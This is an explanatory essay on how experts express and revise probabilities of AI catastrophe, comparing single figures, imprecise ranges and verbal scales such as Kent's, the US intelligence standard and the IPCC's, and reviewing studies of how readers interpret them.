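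### What readers do with a number

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade shows how quickly details get lost. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) criticised the number and quoted him correctly, but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030. That changed the deadline from about ten years to about four, which is a very different forecast, and she was paying closer attention to the number than most readers would.

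Expertise in AI may not transfer to other fields either. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* relays the complaint that most AI insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields where they imagine it would start. Someone who trains language models may have good reasons to think the models will become dangerous, but still be guessing whether an engineered disease could kill everyone.

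Policymakers can also draw unexpected conclusions from a number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose figure is about a thousand times lower. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, refuses to give interviewers a figure because he isn't confident in his answer and thinks the habit of asking makes off-the-cuff numbers seem more important than they are.

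Others give a number and admit how little supports it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Experiments suggest that speakers who admit uncertainty in this way may lose little trust. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed when a figure on a topic such as migration or global warming came with a statement of uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

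Saying nothing about the quality of the evidence may mislead readers more. In two experiments reported in *The Effects of Quality of Evidence Communication on Perception of Public Health Information About COVID-19* (2021), Claudia Schneider and colleagues showed Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevents infection. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less. People told nothing about its quality responded much like those told it was high. Both sets of experiments used figures based on data, so they are only indirect evidence about guesses about the probability of extinction. But if readers treat a bare 10% the same way, they will assume that solid evidence supports it unless the speaker says otherwise.

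## The case for ranges instead of single numbers

People can give a range, such as 5% to 50%, instead of one number to show that the evidence behind an estimate is limited. Some philosophers also argue that limited evidence makes an exact probability unreasonable, so a careful person's belief should itself be a range.

### Thin evidence

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger on the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Answers of 18%, 54% and 91% all look arbitrary, and a cleverer person with the same evidence would do no better. Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce, who developed the theory of ranges, concluded that people in such cases should not have an exact probability. Elga rejects this conclusion, though he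 finds it very natural at first sight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has ever tossed the other. A person who must give an exact probability of heads for each coin will probably say 50% for both, which hides how much more she knows about the first.

Defenders of exact numbers reply that the two coins differ in how far a new toss would move each probability. If someone starts by treating every possible bias of the untested coin as equally likely, a single head raises her probability of heads from 50% to 67%. For the tested coin, which landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, one more head raises it only to 50.5%. But this doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the tested coin, since the two bets are worth the same if both probabilities are 50%.

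### What a range represents

Levi and others represent an imprecise credence by a set of probability functions, each of which gives exact probabilities and obeys the usual rules. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that any function in the set gives it. If the bounds for a catastrophe are 5% and 50%, the bounds for no catastrophe are 50% and 95%, because each function's two probabilities add up to 100%. Walley interpreted the bounds as betting prices. A person with these bounds would pay up to 5p for a bet that pays £1 if the catastrophe happens, would sell the same bet for 50p or more, and could refuse to trade at any price in between.

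An imprecise credence, such as a probability of 5% to 50% for a catastrophe, is different from a 90% interval around a guess. A forecaster who is 90% sure that there will be between 100 and 400 cyberattacks next year has one probability distribution, with 10% of it outside those limits. Somebody can later count the attacks, but not the probability of a catastrophe that happens once or not at all. An imprecise credence also gives no weights to the figures between 5% and 50%. If a person did attach weights to them, she could calculate an average and would be back to a single probability.

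A range also differs from the record of daily answers that a commenter suggested Christiano publish. A person's answers can vary even when the underlying belief is exact, and someone with almost no evidence might say 10% every day out of habit. Levi distinguished beliefs that a person has measured badly from beliefs that remain indeterminate however well she knows her own mind, and he was mainly interested in the second kind.

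### One decision under several rules

Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1, and that a policy would halve its probability, *p*, but cause a loss of 0.1 itself. The expected loss is *p* without the policy and 0.1 + *p*/2 with it, so the policy reduces the expected loss if *p* is above 20%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss without the policy | Expected loss with the policy | Better choice |
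|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.125 | No policy |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | Equal |
| 27.5% | 0.275 | 0.2375 | Policy |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 | Policy |

If a decision-maker can say only that *p* lies between 5% and 50%, her choice depends on her decision rule. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main ones. Maximality rules out an option only if some single alternative does better at every probability in the range. Doing nothing is better at 5% and the policy is better at 50%, so she may choose either. Under the worst-case rule, she compares the largest expected losses, 0.5 for doing nothing and 0.35 for the policy, and chooses the policy. Under a best-case rule, she compares the smallest, 0.05 for doing nothing and 0.125 for the policy, and chooses to do nothing.

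Averaging the two ends gives 27.5%, which favours the policy, while their geometric mean, about 16%, favours doing nothing.

Whether the worst-case rule supports strong action against AI depends on what the decision-maker is uncertain about. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI would probably increase the risk. If she can't rule out that the policy would raise *p* by a tenth, the policy's largest expected loss becomes 0.55 + 0.1, or 0.65, and under the worst-case rule she should do nothing. At the top of her range, the policy has to cut the risk by more than a fifth to be worth its cost.

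With a third option, the permissive rules also give different results. A weaker measure that costs 0.05 and cuts *p* by a fifth is never the best of the three, but it beats the policy at 5% and doing nothing at 50%, so maximality allows it. E-admissibility, a stricter rule, accepts only options that are best at some probability in the range, so it rejects the weaker measure. The worst-case rule can even require an option that E-admissibility rejects. In an example by Troffaes with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%, the worst-case rule selects a bet that pays the same either way, although at each probability in that range at least one other bet is better.

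A single number avoids all this, because she does nothing at 15% and adopts the policy at 25%. If she wrote 25% only because a form had space for one number, her decision is arbitrary, and a colleague with the same evidence could just as reasonably have written 15%. If she wrote it because the arguments for a high risk seemed somewhat stronger to her, the number reflects a judgement that the range leaves out. Very close to the threshold, her choice of number hardly matters, because at 19% or 21% the wrong decision is worse than the right one by only 0.005.

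### Foolish sequences of choices

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities, because ranges permit foolish sequences of choices. Someone offers a person two bets on rain, one right after the other, and describes both in advance. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, so it makes no sense to refuse both. Bet A is a bad bet if the probability of rain is above 60%, and Bet B is a bad bet if it is below 40%. Under maximality, a person whose range is 10% to 80% may therefore refuse each bet in turn and miss the guaranteed $5.

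The policy has the same problem. Maximality permits the decision-maker to adopt it for 0.1 and then, before it has had any effect, scrap it for a refund of 0.05. She would lose 0.05 and gain nothing. She could not do both with one fixed probability, because adopting the policy makes sense only at 20% or more and scrapping it only at 10% or less.

Elga considers several ways a person with a range of probabilities could avoid this problem. The person could bet as if their probability were the midpoint of the range, but then their evidence would determine an exact betting price, which ranges were meant to avoid. They could narrow the range to fit each choice, but then putting on a raincoat would make them more confident of rain. Or they could plan to make their later choices fit their earlier ones. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money has no reason to keep such a plan once Bet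 A is no longer available.

Elga's argument does not work against the worst-case rule, as Sahlin and Weirich argued in *Unsharp sharpness* and Elga conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. A person who follows this rule and thinks ahead knows that if she takes Bet A, she will also take Bet B, because together they guarantee $5. If she refuses Bet A, she will refuse Bet B too and get nothing, so she takes both. But Elga notes that the same rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

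In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices. Elga's objection also gives little support to the single numbers people publish, because someone who says 22% on Monday and 9% on Tuesday could adopt a policy and then scrap it, just as someone with a range could.

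### When learning widens the range

New information can widen a range, an effect philosophers call dilation. The philosopher Roger White devised a puzzle about dilation that can be adapted to the catastrophe. A referee who knows whether the catastrophe will happen takes a fair coin and writes "catastrophe" on one side and "no catastrophe" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. The referee then paints over the original markings so that nobody else can tell which side is heads.

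Before the toss, every member of the decision-maker's committee gives heads 50%. The coin lands with "catastrophe" facing up, so it has landed heads only if a catastrophe is coming. Her probability for heads now ranges from 5% to 50%. If "no catastrophe" had faced up, it would have ranged from 50% to 95%. She knew before looking that her range would widen either way, so it is odd that she began with exactly 50%.

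One reply is that each committee member has reasoned correctly. A group of people with different exact probabilities for the catastrophe would also agree on heads before the toss and disagree afterward. But even if dilation is reasonable, readers can't treat the width of a range as a measure of how little someone knows.

Ordinary evidence can widen a range too. If the decision-maker observes something four times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, her range of 5% to 50% becomes about 17% to 80%. Every probability in the range has risen, but the range has widened from 45 percentage points to 63. Much stronger evidence would narrow it by pushing both ends towards 100%.

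If she had started with a range of 0% to 100%, to express complete ignorance, no evidence of this kind could have narrowed it, because such evidence doesn't change a probability of 0% or 100%. Someone who hopes to learn anything therefore has to start with a range that excludes some probabilities.

### Consequences that nobody can foresee

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves applies ranges to the long-run effects of ordinary actions. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds and so changes which children they conceive, with consequences that continue for thousands of years. Greaves doesn't think this should trouble anyone deciding whether to help. For every story in which helping leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out in the expected value.

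Paying for bed nets to prevent malaria is harder to assess. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or may reduce it because parents choose to have fewer children. A larger population may damage the environment or speed up invention. The arguments on each side are of different kinds, so there is no symmetry to justify giving them equal weight. Greaves explores the idea that a person should then have a range of probabilities, some of which favour donating and some of which don't. She allows that a sceptic may be right that everyone should just settle on exact probabilities and act on them.

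Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, uses ranges and maximality to argue that someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. The Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for roughly $4,500, while Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. But the future could be so large that a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point in the risk of human extinction could outweigh the direct benefits of either donation, and nobody knows which donation would change that risk for the better. Mogensen suspects that efforts aimed directly at preventing extinction face the same problem, because there is little good evidence that they work.

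Mogensen's argument requires ranges wide enough to include some probabilities that favour Make-A-Wish. He admits he can't prove that they should be so wide, and relies largely on intuition. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* questions whether such ranges have edges. Probabilities become gradually less plausible towards the extremes, so there is no good reason to put an endpoint in one place rather than slightly to either side, yet the choice could change which actions maximality allows. On the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026, someone who posted a summary of Elga's paper *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* agreed with him that probabilities should be exact, and was therefore unconcerned by a newer argument that people have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another. Accepting exact probabilities blocks that conclusion, but doesn't tell anyone which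 probabilities to have.

### What stated ranges tell a reader

A range helps readers only if people choose its width with some care. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited estimated how AI would change ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those values. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop run by superforecasters and estimated again.

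Murray and colleagues reasoned that experts who disagree with their peers should be less certain. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts tended to give wider ranges when they disagreed more with the group, and others hardly did.

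This doesn't test whether the ranges contained the truth, since the whole group could have been wrong. An expert who knew something the others didn't would be right to give a narrow range far from the average. The correlations may also be inflated, because questions about large quantities, such as the number of attackers, tend to produce wider ranges and bigger disagreements than questions about probabilities. These ranges also weren't imprecise credences, since the experts gave a best guess and said how confident they were in each range.

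For the decision-maker in the example, a report of "5% to 50%" is useful because it includes 20%, the point at which the policy becomes worthwhile. She learns that the evidence doesn't settle whether to adopt it, which "25%" would have hidden. If the range had been 25% to 50%, adopting the policy would have been the right choice under every rule above, as long as it does halve the risk.

A range doesn't show which part of it the forecaster finds most plausible. One commenter said that a forecaster who gives "10% to 40%" should either combine the analysis into one figure, perhaps 30%, or explain what would lead to each end. Otherwise, the commenter would use the midpoint, 25%, and lose the forecaster's judgement. Wide ranges, like the word "could", are also hard to get wrong, and they can't be graded with the Brier score, which requires a single number.

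The endpoints of a range are no easier to justify than a single number. If thin evidence can't support exactly 25%, it is hard to see how it could support a lower bound of exactly 5%. Under maximality, raising the lower bound from 19% to 21% changes the policy from optional to required. Some philosophers use ranges with imprecise endpoints, which reflect the evidence better but make the decision rules harder to apply.

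Occasionally the endpoints of a range follow from other beliefs. Suppose a person gives a 55% chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century and a 50% chance that nobody finds a way to control it in that time, and thinks a catastrophe will happen if and only if both are true. If she has no idea how the two are related, she can conclude only that the chance of catastrophe is between 5% and 50%. This range still depends on exact inputs. If she had said 45% instead of 55%, it would have been 0% to 45%.

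## The case for verbal labels, and how readers understand them

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had agreed to the wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalled that a senior State Department planner asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

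Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. The lowest odds they gave were 20 to 80 and the highest were 80 to 20. They had all worked on the sentence together and accepted it, although some thought an attack improbable and others expected one. It was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether they had really agreed on the earlier ones.

### Kent's scale and the "poets"

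Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to match words to numerical odds. They first gave each of eleven phrases its own odds, but decided that their evidence could never support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five grades of probability.

| Term | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
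| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent reserved "possible" for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate. He banned phrases such as "serious possibility" and "just possible", which imply odds without stating them. Under his rule, a writer who thinks nobody can estimate the chance of a universe run by aliens should call it "possible", without a modifier.

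Many of Kent's colleagues laughed at his scale or ignored it. He called his more serious opponents "poets". One of them accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. The poets liked phrases such as "may well", because these let a writer suggest a likelihood when the evidence was too weak for "probably". Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss a word's defined meaning however carefully the writer chooses it. Kent admitted this was true and said he deplored it.

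Kent gave up hope of printing the chart in every estimate. Nobody was going to tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had just written was against the rules. Kent himself explained "unlikely" as about one chance in four, although his chart put it at 30%. He also noticed that "we believe it is likely", taken literally, means 75% of 75%, or only 56%. He decided that "likely" should express the odds and that "we believe" should not change them.

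Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey on what such expressions mean. Respondents generally agreed about "probable" and some equivalents, but disagreed considerably about others.

### Two official scales

In January 1976, according to a history published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with putting percentages in two of its main series of reports. The current American rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of seven terms.

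The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own seven-term scale. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the version below.

| US intelligence terms | Range | IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
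| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

IPCC authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

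The same word can mean different things on the two scales. A 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to an IPCC author. A 40% chance is "unlikely" to the analyst and "about as likely as not" to the IPCC author. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) used a third scale for their survey answers, on which "unlikely" meant 5–20%.

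The IPCC's ranges overlap, unlike the American ones, which only meet at their edges. An outcome with a probability of 99.5% is "virtually certain", "very likely" and "likely" all at once, so an IPCC author who writes "likely" hasn't ruled out near certainty. The IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* gives an earlier version, which limited "likely" to 66–90% and "very likely" to 90–99%, so anyone comparing the word "likely" across reports needs to check which definition applied. Mastrandrea and colleagues also call the boundaries "fuzzy", so an author doesn't have to decide whether a probability is 65% or 67%.

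The IPCC uses a separate scale for the quality of the evidence. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence on this scale isn't a probability, although the earlier Fourth Assessment defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct.

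This separation addresses the problem of the two coins, one tossed a hundred times and one never tossed. An IPCC author could call heads "about as likely as not" for the first coin. But Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use that phrase to express a lack of knowledge, so for the second coin the author should describe the evidence without giving a likelihood.

The same rule would exclude many estimates about the long-run future. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, IPCC authors report those two ratings without a likelihood term. Soares's 90% estimate for a largely unconscious universe under misaligned AI is "very likely" on both scales, but he had little direct evidence and others disagreed. An IPCC author would probably write only "limited evidence, low agreement".

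American analysts also rate their confidence separately from likelihood, and ODNI forbids them to put the two in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could easily connect "high" with the attack.

### What words do well

People who prefer words to numbers often say that a number implies more precision than they have. Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, developed this into a rule that a statement of probability should be no more precise than the speaker's uncertainty, which can be no more precise than the event. A forecaster can sensibly say there is a good chance that the temperature will be above 75°F at noon. But "a 70% chance that noon will be warm" is meaningless because "warm" is undefined.

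Many statements of P(doom) break this rule, because "doom" is as vague as "warm". Replacing "20%" with "unlikely" would make the probability equally vague. Defining the event, as Christiano did with his three separate answers, is more useful when possible.

Words can also express something that a bare range leaves out, namely which part of the range the speaker thinks fits best. Psychologists represent the meaning of a word with a membership function, which scores every probability from 0 (the word doesn't fit at all) to 1 (it fits perfectly). Suppose that for some speaker "unlikely" fits 10% perfectly, 20% with a score of 0.6 and 30% with a score of 0.4, and fits nothing else. One way to summarise the word as a single number is to average the probabilities, weighted by their scores:

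(1 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30%) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 17%.

A speaker might use "unlikely" to mean 10% to 30%, with the lower end more probable. Giving only the range would lose that leaning and suggest a midpoint of 20%. But the word helps the listener only if both people associate it with much the same distribution of probabilities.

Words also come more easily than numbers. Children learn to talk before they learn to use numbers, and Dhami and Mandel report in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that adults use, on average, no more than ten probability terms. But Thomas Wallsten and others found in early experiments that most people would rather give probabilities in words and receive them in numbers.

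One explanation for this "preference paradox" is that vagueness mainly benefits the speaker. Forecasters who use words can keep their credibility after a mistake and soften bad news. But speakers also have better reasons for choosing words. According to Dhami and Mandel, people tend to use words when their uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and numbers when it comes from natural variation in outcomes. Doctors become more willing to give numbers when a drug's side effect is severe. Knowledge about the long-run future of AI is very limited, which favors words, but the stakes are extreme, which favors numbers, so it is unsurprising that researchers disagree about which to use.

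### Decisions based on words

Verbal labels are vague, but Budescu and Wallsten concluded that the standard advice to prefer numbers is not always right. They suggested that people keep a vague opinion while gathering information and narrow it when they have to act, because "one can have imprecise opinions, but one cannot take imprecise actions".

Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993), in *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments*, tested whether judgements stated in words are less accurate to begin with. Each participant chose a small vocabulary and matched the terms to numbers. Their verbal judgements scored about as well as numerical ones. These were ideal conditions for words because the experimenters knew what each participant meant by each term, unlike the State Department when it read estimates from Kent's board.

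Words also work better for some decisions than for others. People mostly agree that "likely" is more probable than "unlikely", and someone choosing between two bets with equal prizes only needs to know which is more probable. Words are harder to use when an action is worthwhile only above a particular probability. The policy in the earlier example was worth adopting only if the risk of catastrophe was above 20%. A risk described as "unlikely" would justify the policy on the American scale, where the term starts at 20%, but might not on the IPCC's scale, where the term also covers lower probabilities.

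### What readers take the words to mean

The largest experiment tested how readers interpret the IPCC's own sentences. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the results, which came from almost 11,000 responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and for each gave the probability they thought the authors meant, with a lower and an upper bound.

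In every sample, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than intended. One sentence said it was "very likely", meaning at least 90% probable, that heatwaves and heavy rain would become more frequent. Most readers put the probability at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

Some participants could look up the official ranges through a link, but they clicked it only about one time in eight. Others saw the range printed beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Agreement with the official meaning was 27% with the link and 40% with the printed ranges. Printing the ranges also made interpretations more similar across languages.

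The low scores may partly reflect the IPCC's choice of ranges. Budescu and others used American participants' everyday understanding of the four terms to draw up new ranges, then tested these on British and Australian participants. About 40% of the answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Budescu recommended that the IPCC adopt non-overlapping ranges closer to ordinary usage and print a range whenever an author uses one of the terms.

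Beliefs about climate change also affected the answers. Someone who doubts that heatwaves will become more frequent may say 70% because that is their own estimate, even though the question asked what the authors meant. Better definitions can't remove that kind of disagreement, and readers with strong views about AI might also answer with their own estimates.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test with the American scale and sentences from US intelligence reports. They randomly assigned 924 people to one of four formats: the word alone, a link to the table of ranges, a range that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over the word, or a range in brackets. Participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the authors meant.

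The main measure was how far a reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, a reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 percentage points (5% to 15%) and together cover 19 (1% to 20%), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
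| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only about half of the participants who had the link or the mouse-over ever used it. But even when the range appeared in brackets, nearly one in five best estimates fell outside it, so some readers either overlooked the numbers or didn't accept them.

The word alone looks better in the second column than in the first. A reader might think "likely" most probably means 70% but could mean anything from 40% to 95%. That best estimate falls within the official range of 55–80%, but the reader's own range is much wider. Readers often get the general level of a probability right but misjudge how much the word rules out.

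Interpretations also vary between studies. "Unlikely" averaged 29% in the test by Wintle and colleagues, compared with 44% in one of Budescu's earlier studies of IPCC sentences. The participants, sentences and definitions all differed, so it is hard to say which caused the gap.

The evidence is mixed on how much one person's interpretation of a probability word changes. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes reviews in which each person used a word fairly consistently, but people differed a good deal from one another. Other studies found that the same person's interpretation shifted with the context.

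Verbal labels work especially badly for small probabilities, and many estimates of extinction risk are small. Readers usually take terms meant for chances below 10% to mean something much higher. A review of 24 health studies, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, found that people on average took "rare" to mean a 10% risk. If a forecaster thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand and calls it "rare", readers could take it to be a hundred times higher.

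### Unlikely, or a small possibility?

Two phrases can suggest nearly the same probability but leave different impressions. "There is a small possibility of a flood" directs attention to the flood, while "a flood is unlikely" directs attention to its absence. Kent wrote that if something important has a 30% chance of happening, calling it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than the writer intends.

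Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues measured the effect in eight experiments with 4,150 participants, published in 2025 as *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one experiment, 481 people in Britain read forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". They took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher chance (about 24%) than "a small possibility" (about 19%).

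| Response | "Unlikely" | "A small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Matched the phrase to a sea-level rise that no model had produced | 60% | 11% |

These differences matter for an estimate like Christiano's 22% chance of AI takeover. "AI takeover is unlikely" and "there is a small possibility of AI takeover" are both fair summaries, but the first might suggest that he was contradicting other researchers or dismissing a far-fetched idea. The experiments were about climate, so the size of the effect could differ for AI.

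Numbers also have a direction. In another of the experiments, "a 10–33% probability" drew attention to the event happening, much as "a small probability" did. Participants thought more scientists would agree with either phrase than with "unlikely". The wording made no clear difference to how worried they were.

The choice of phrase can affect what people do. Juanchich and colleagues describe a computer game in which players were less willing to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was said to have "a small probability". In an experiment cited by Wintle and colleagues, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of working as when its success was called "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

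Writers who combine a word with a number should put the number first if they want readers to use it. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a comparison of "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)", in which readers had to say which outcomes fitted the description. They tended to pick outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it when the word came first, but their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one when the number came first.

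### What an official definition fixes

An official definition commits the writer to a claim that other people can check. If American analysts call many events "likely", others can later check whether between 55% and 80% of them happened. The definition also helps colleagues discover a disagreement like the one on Kent's board before they publish. Wintle and colleagues cite a Canadian intelligence unit that added numbers such as "1/10" to its verbal forecasts between 2004 and 2011. Analysts resisted at first, partly because the numbers might look like scientific measurements, but they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgements.

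The commitment depends on writers using the scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who had written or edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage used the American framework. The analyst thought seven categories were too many and proposed four. One of the four is "possible", defined as 30–50%, although Kent had reserved that word for cases where nobody could estimate the odds.

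Even when a writer follows the scale, readers can't tell from a label where in its range the writer's belief lies, so rounding a forecast to a label can lose accuracy. The scale also doesn't define the event, so "AI catastrophe is unlikely" remains ambiguous until the writer says what counts as a catastrophe.

The official scales are least informative for very low probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. On the American scale, 3% is "almost no chance" and 0.38% has no term, because the lowest range stops at 1%. On the IPCC's scale, 0.38% is "exceptionally unlikely", but the same term also covers one chance in a billion.

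## How estimates change with reflection, argument and evidence

Christiano warned that his 50% might be 66% or 33% on another day, even without new information. Other people have changed their estimates by as much after spotting a mistake, hearing an argument or watching a new AI system at work. Readers who see only the old and new figures can't tell why an estimate changed, so they don't know whether it improved, as it would after correcting a mistake, or only shifted with the forecaster's mood.

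### Four reasons for a new number

A person may change an estimate because she learns a fact, fixes an inconsistency among her estimates, or considers an argument she had neglected. Her estimates may also vary because of noise, which is day-to-day variation she couldn't justify.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is mostly about new facts. Its author raised the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%, as AI systems became able to complete very large software projects. This slightly more than doubled the odds, so if the new facts alone explain the change, they must have been slightly more than twice as likely if automation is coming by that date as if it isn't. But the author also called these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", so some of the change may have come from something other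 than the new facts.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, changed his estimate mainly to fix an inconsistency. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about 8%, so he was implying that once such systems existed, he would be 92% confident of coming through safely. He soon realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, and more than doubled his estimate. Looking back, he wasn't sure whether worrying new evidence had also arrived, but he thought he might simply have been wrong.

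All four causes appear in two posts that the same person wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum a year apart. In 2025 the author considered eleven claims that, if true, could each mean humanity survives AI, such as that superintelligence is far off or that people can learn to control it. Multiplying the chances that the claims are false gave a 37.5% probability of doom. The author thought this was far too high and cut it to 3.38% because past predictions of the end of the world had failed, superforecasters gave low estimates, and AI developers and officials didn't seem alarmed. In 2026 the same calculation gave 42.2% before the adjustments and 17.42% after.

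New facts account for little of that rise. The author had become more worried because AI agents had improved, but more hopeful that people would catch a dangerous system in time because a series of AI incidents had got governments' attention. With the old adjustments, these changes would have raised the final figure only from 3.4% to about 4%. Most of the rest came from arguments the author had neglected. For example, nobody can look back on a prediction of human extinction that came true, so a record of failed predictions is weak evidence of safety. Officials may also say nothing about a danger because they have missed it or fear for their careers.

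Of the old adjustments, the author kept only the one for superforecasters, whose median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, and gave it a weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

The author admitted that the 60% was largely arbitrary. The previous year's weight of 80% would have given 9.1%. Keeping 60% but averaging log-odds instead of probabilities, an alternative the author mentioned, would have given 4.9%. The choice of average therefore affected the estimate more than a year of news about AI did. Someone who made that choice again each week could report estimates that varied widely even if their beliefs stayed the same.

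### What a consistent person can expect

In a later essay, published in 2023, Carlsmith discussed people who become more worried each time a better AI model comes out. He asked why they weren't already worried if they had expected the better model.

Suppose a person is 80% sure that a coming AI model will be frighteningly capable. She would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today should be the weighted average:

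0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

She thinks there is an 80% chance that her estimate is about to rise by 8 points and a 20% chance that it will fall by 32. Since 0.8 × 8 equals 0.2 × 32, the average change she expects is zero. If it were above zero, she should raise her estimate now until she no longer expected it to rise on average.

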